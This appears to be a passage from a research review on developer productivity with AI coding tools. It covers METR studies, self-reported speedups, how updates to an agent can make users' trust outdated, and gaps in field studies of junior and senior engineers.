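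The returning developers may have benefited from better models, more practice or both. If practice mattered, we might expect them to gain more than the recruits, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. METR also did not measure how much practice each group had with the newer tools for this comparison.

The true benefit was probably larger than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who trusted AI most, and the tasks on which they trusted it most, were therefore more likely to be missing from the data.

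Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced the time spent by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, compared with 6 percent overall. A developer can overestimate the average benefit and still choose sensibly which tasks to give the AI.

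Newer estimates are much higher but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents with more experience using AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work. They may have learned to use the tools better, or people who benefit most may use them most. The experienced respondents could also be overrating what they do with AI, much as other users overrate their own skill.

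METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, and METR thinks this may have made their estimates more accurate, or may have led them to overcorrect. In a separate exploratory analysis of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that they finished tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but described this as a rough upper limit on the real benefit.

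### When an update makes experience out of date

A person who has used an AI tool for a year may have used several systems under one name. *Learning to Trust* and the ship experiments showed that people can adjust to misleading confidence or changing reliability when they see every outcome. At work, people choose which tasks to give the AI and which answers to check. Their past experience affects those choices, and so affects what they can learn next.

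A developer who stops using an agent to reorganise old code because it does this badly will see no evidence of improvement if the next version is much better at it. A decline is easier to notice, but only where the developer still checks the agent's work. The table shows a hypothetical update that makes an agent better on average, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of task.

| Agent's accuracy | Before the update | After the update |
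|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 95% | 90% |
| Reorganising code | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 77.5% | 90% |

A developer who learned from the old version to check only the reorganised code will now miss twice as many errors in the tests, because the agent gets 10 percent of them wrong instead of 5 percent. The developer will also spend more time than before checking reorganised code that is already right. Someone whose trust matched the old version on both kinds of task would therefore trust the new one too much on tests and too little on reorganised code.

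Domain expertise should keep more of its value when the agent is updated. Someone who can judge the agent's work directly can notice a change by checking it, while a novice who relies on the agent's past record has to see how the updated agent performs over time. No field study seems to have tested this difference.

Updates don't always matter this much. In the customer support study, workers who got a later version of the tool gained about as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one, so experience with earlier versions may have remained a fairly good guide.

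Learning is harder to separate from changes in the system with Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust was part of the reason. If people learn slowly, a sudden improvement would produce gradual growth, but so would a steadily improving product or more ambitious tasks. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

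Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, so the fall doesn't show that they became less careful.

Sometimes a company replaces the tool altogether. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company that collected data on its developers' use of Cursor from February 2025. The company dropped Cursor a year later, after many developers had begun using Claude Code. The records don't show which model a developer was using or when it changed. A researcher who counted months of AI use in such data would combine experience with several systems, some of which no longer existed.

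### Junior and senior staff over time

No field study published by late 2026 appears to have followed junior and senior staff through months of using the same coding agent and measured how well each group's trust matched the agent's reliability. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) compares engineers at both levels, but only in the summer of 2025, and juniors did hands-on programming while seniors reflected on their past experience and reviewed code. The researchers recommend that future studies give both groups the same tasks or follow people over time.

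*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) follows a group of professional engineers for six months. It cites a review of 39 studies of AI assistants and developer productivity, most of which did not follow developers over time. It focuses on how engineers experience their work, including mental effort and feedback, rather than on whether they accept the right code.

None of these field studies varied transparency separately for experts and novices. In the customer support study, everyone with the tool got the same kind of suggestions and links. Claude Code's users chose how to supervise it, which affected how much of its work they could see, so people who already trusted the agent may have chosen to see less. A company could get better evidence by introducing explanations in stages, as was done with the support tool, and randomizing which new and long-serving workers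 get them first. It would also need independent experts to judge a sample of the suggestions, including those that workers ignored.
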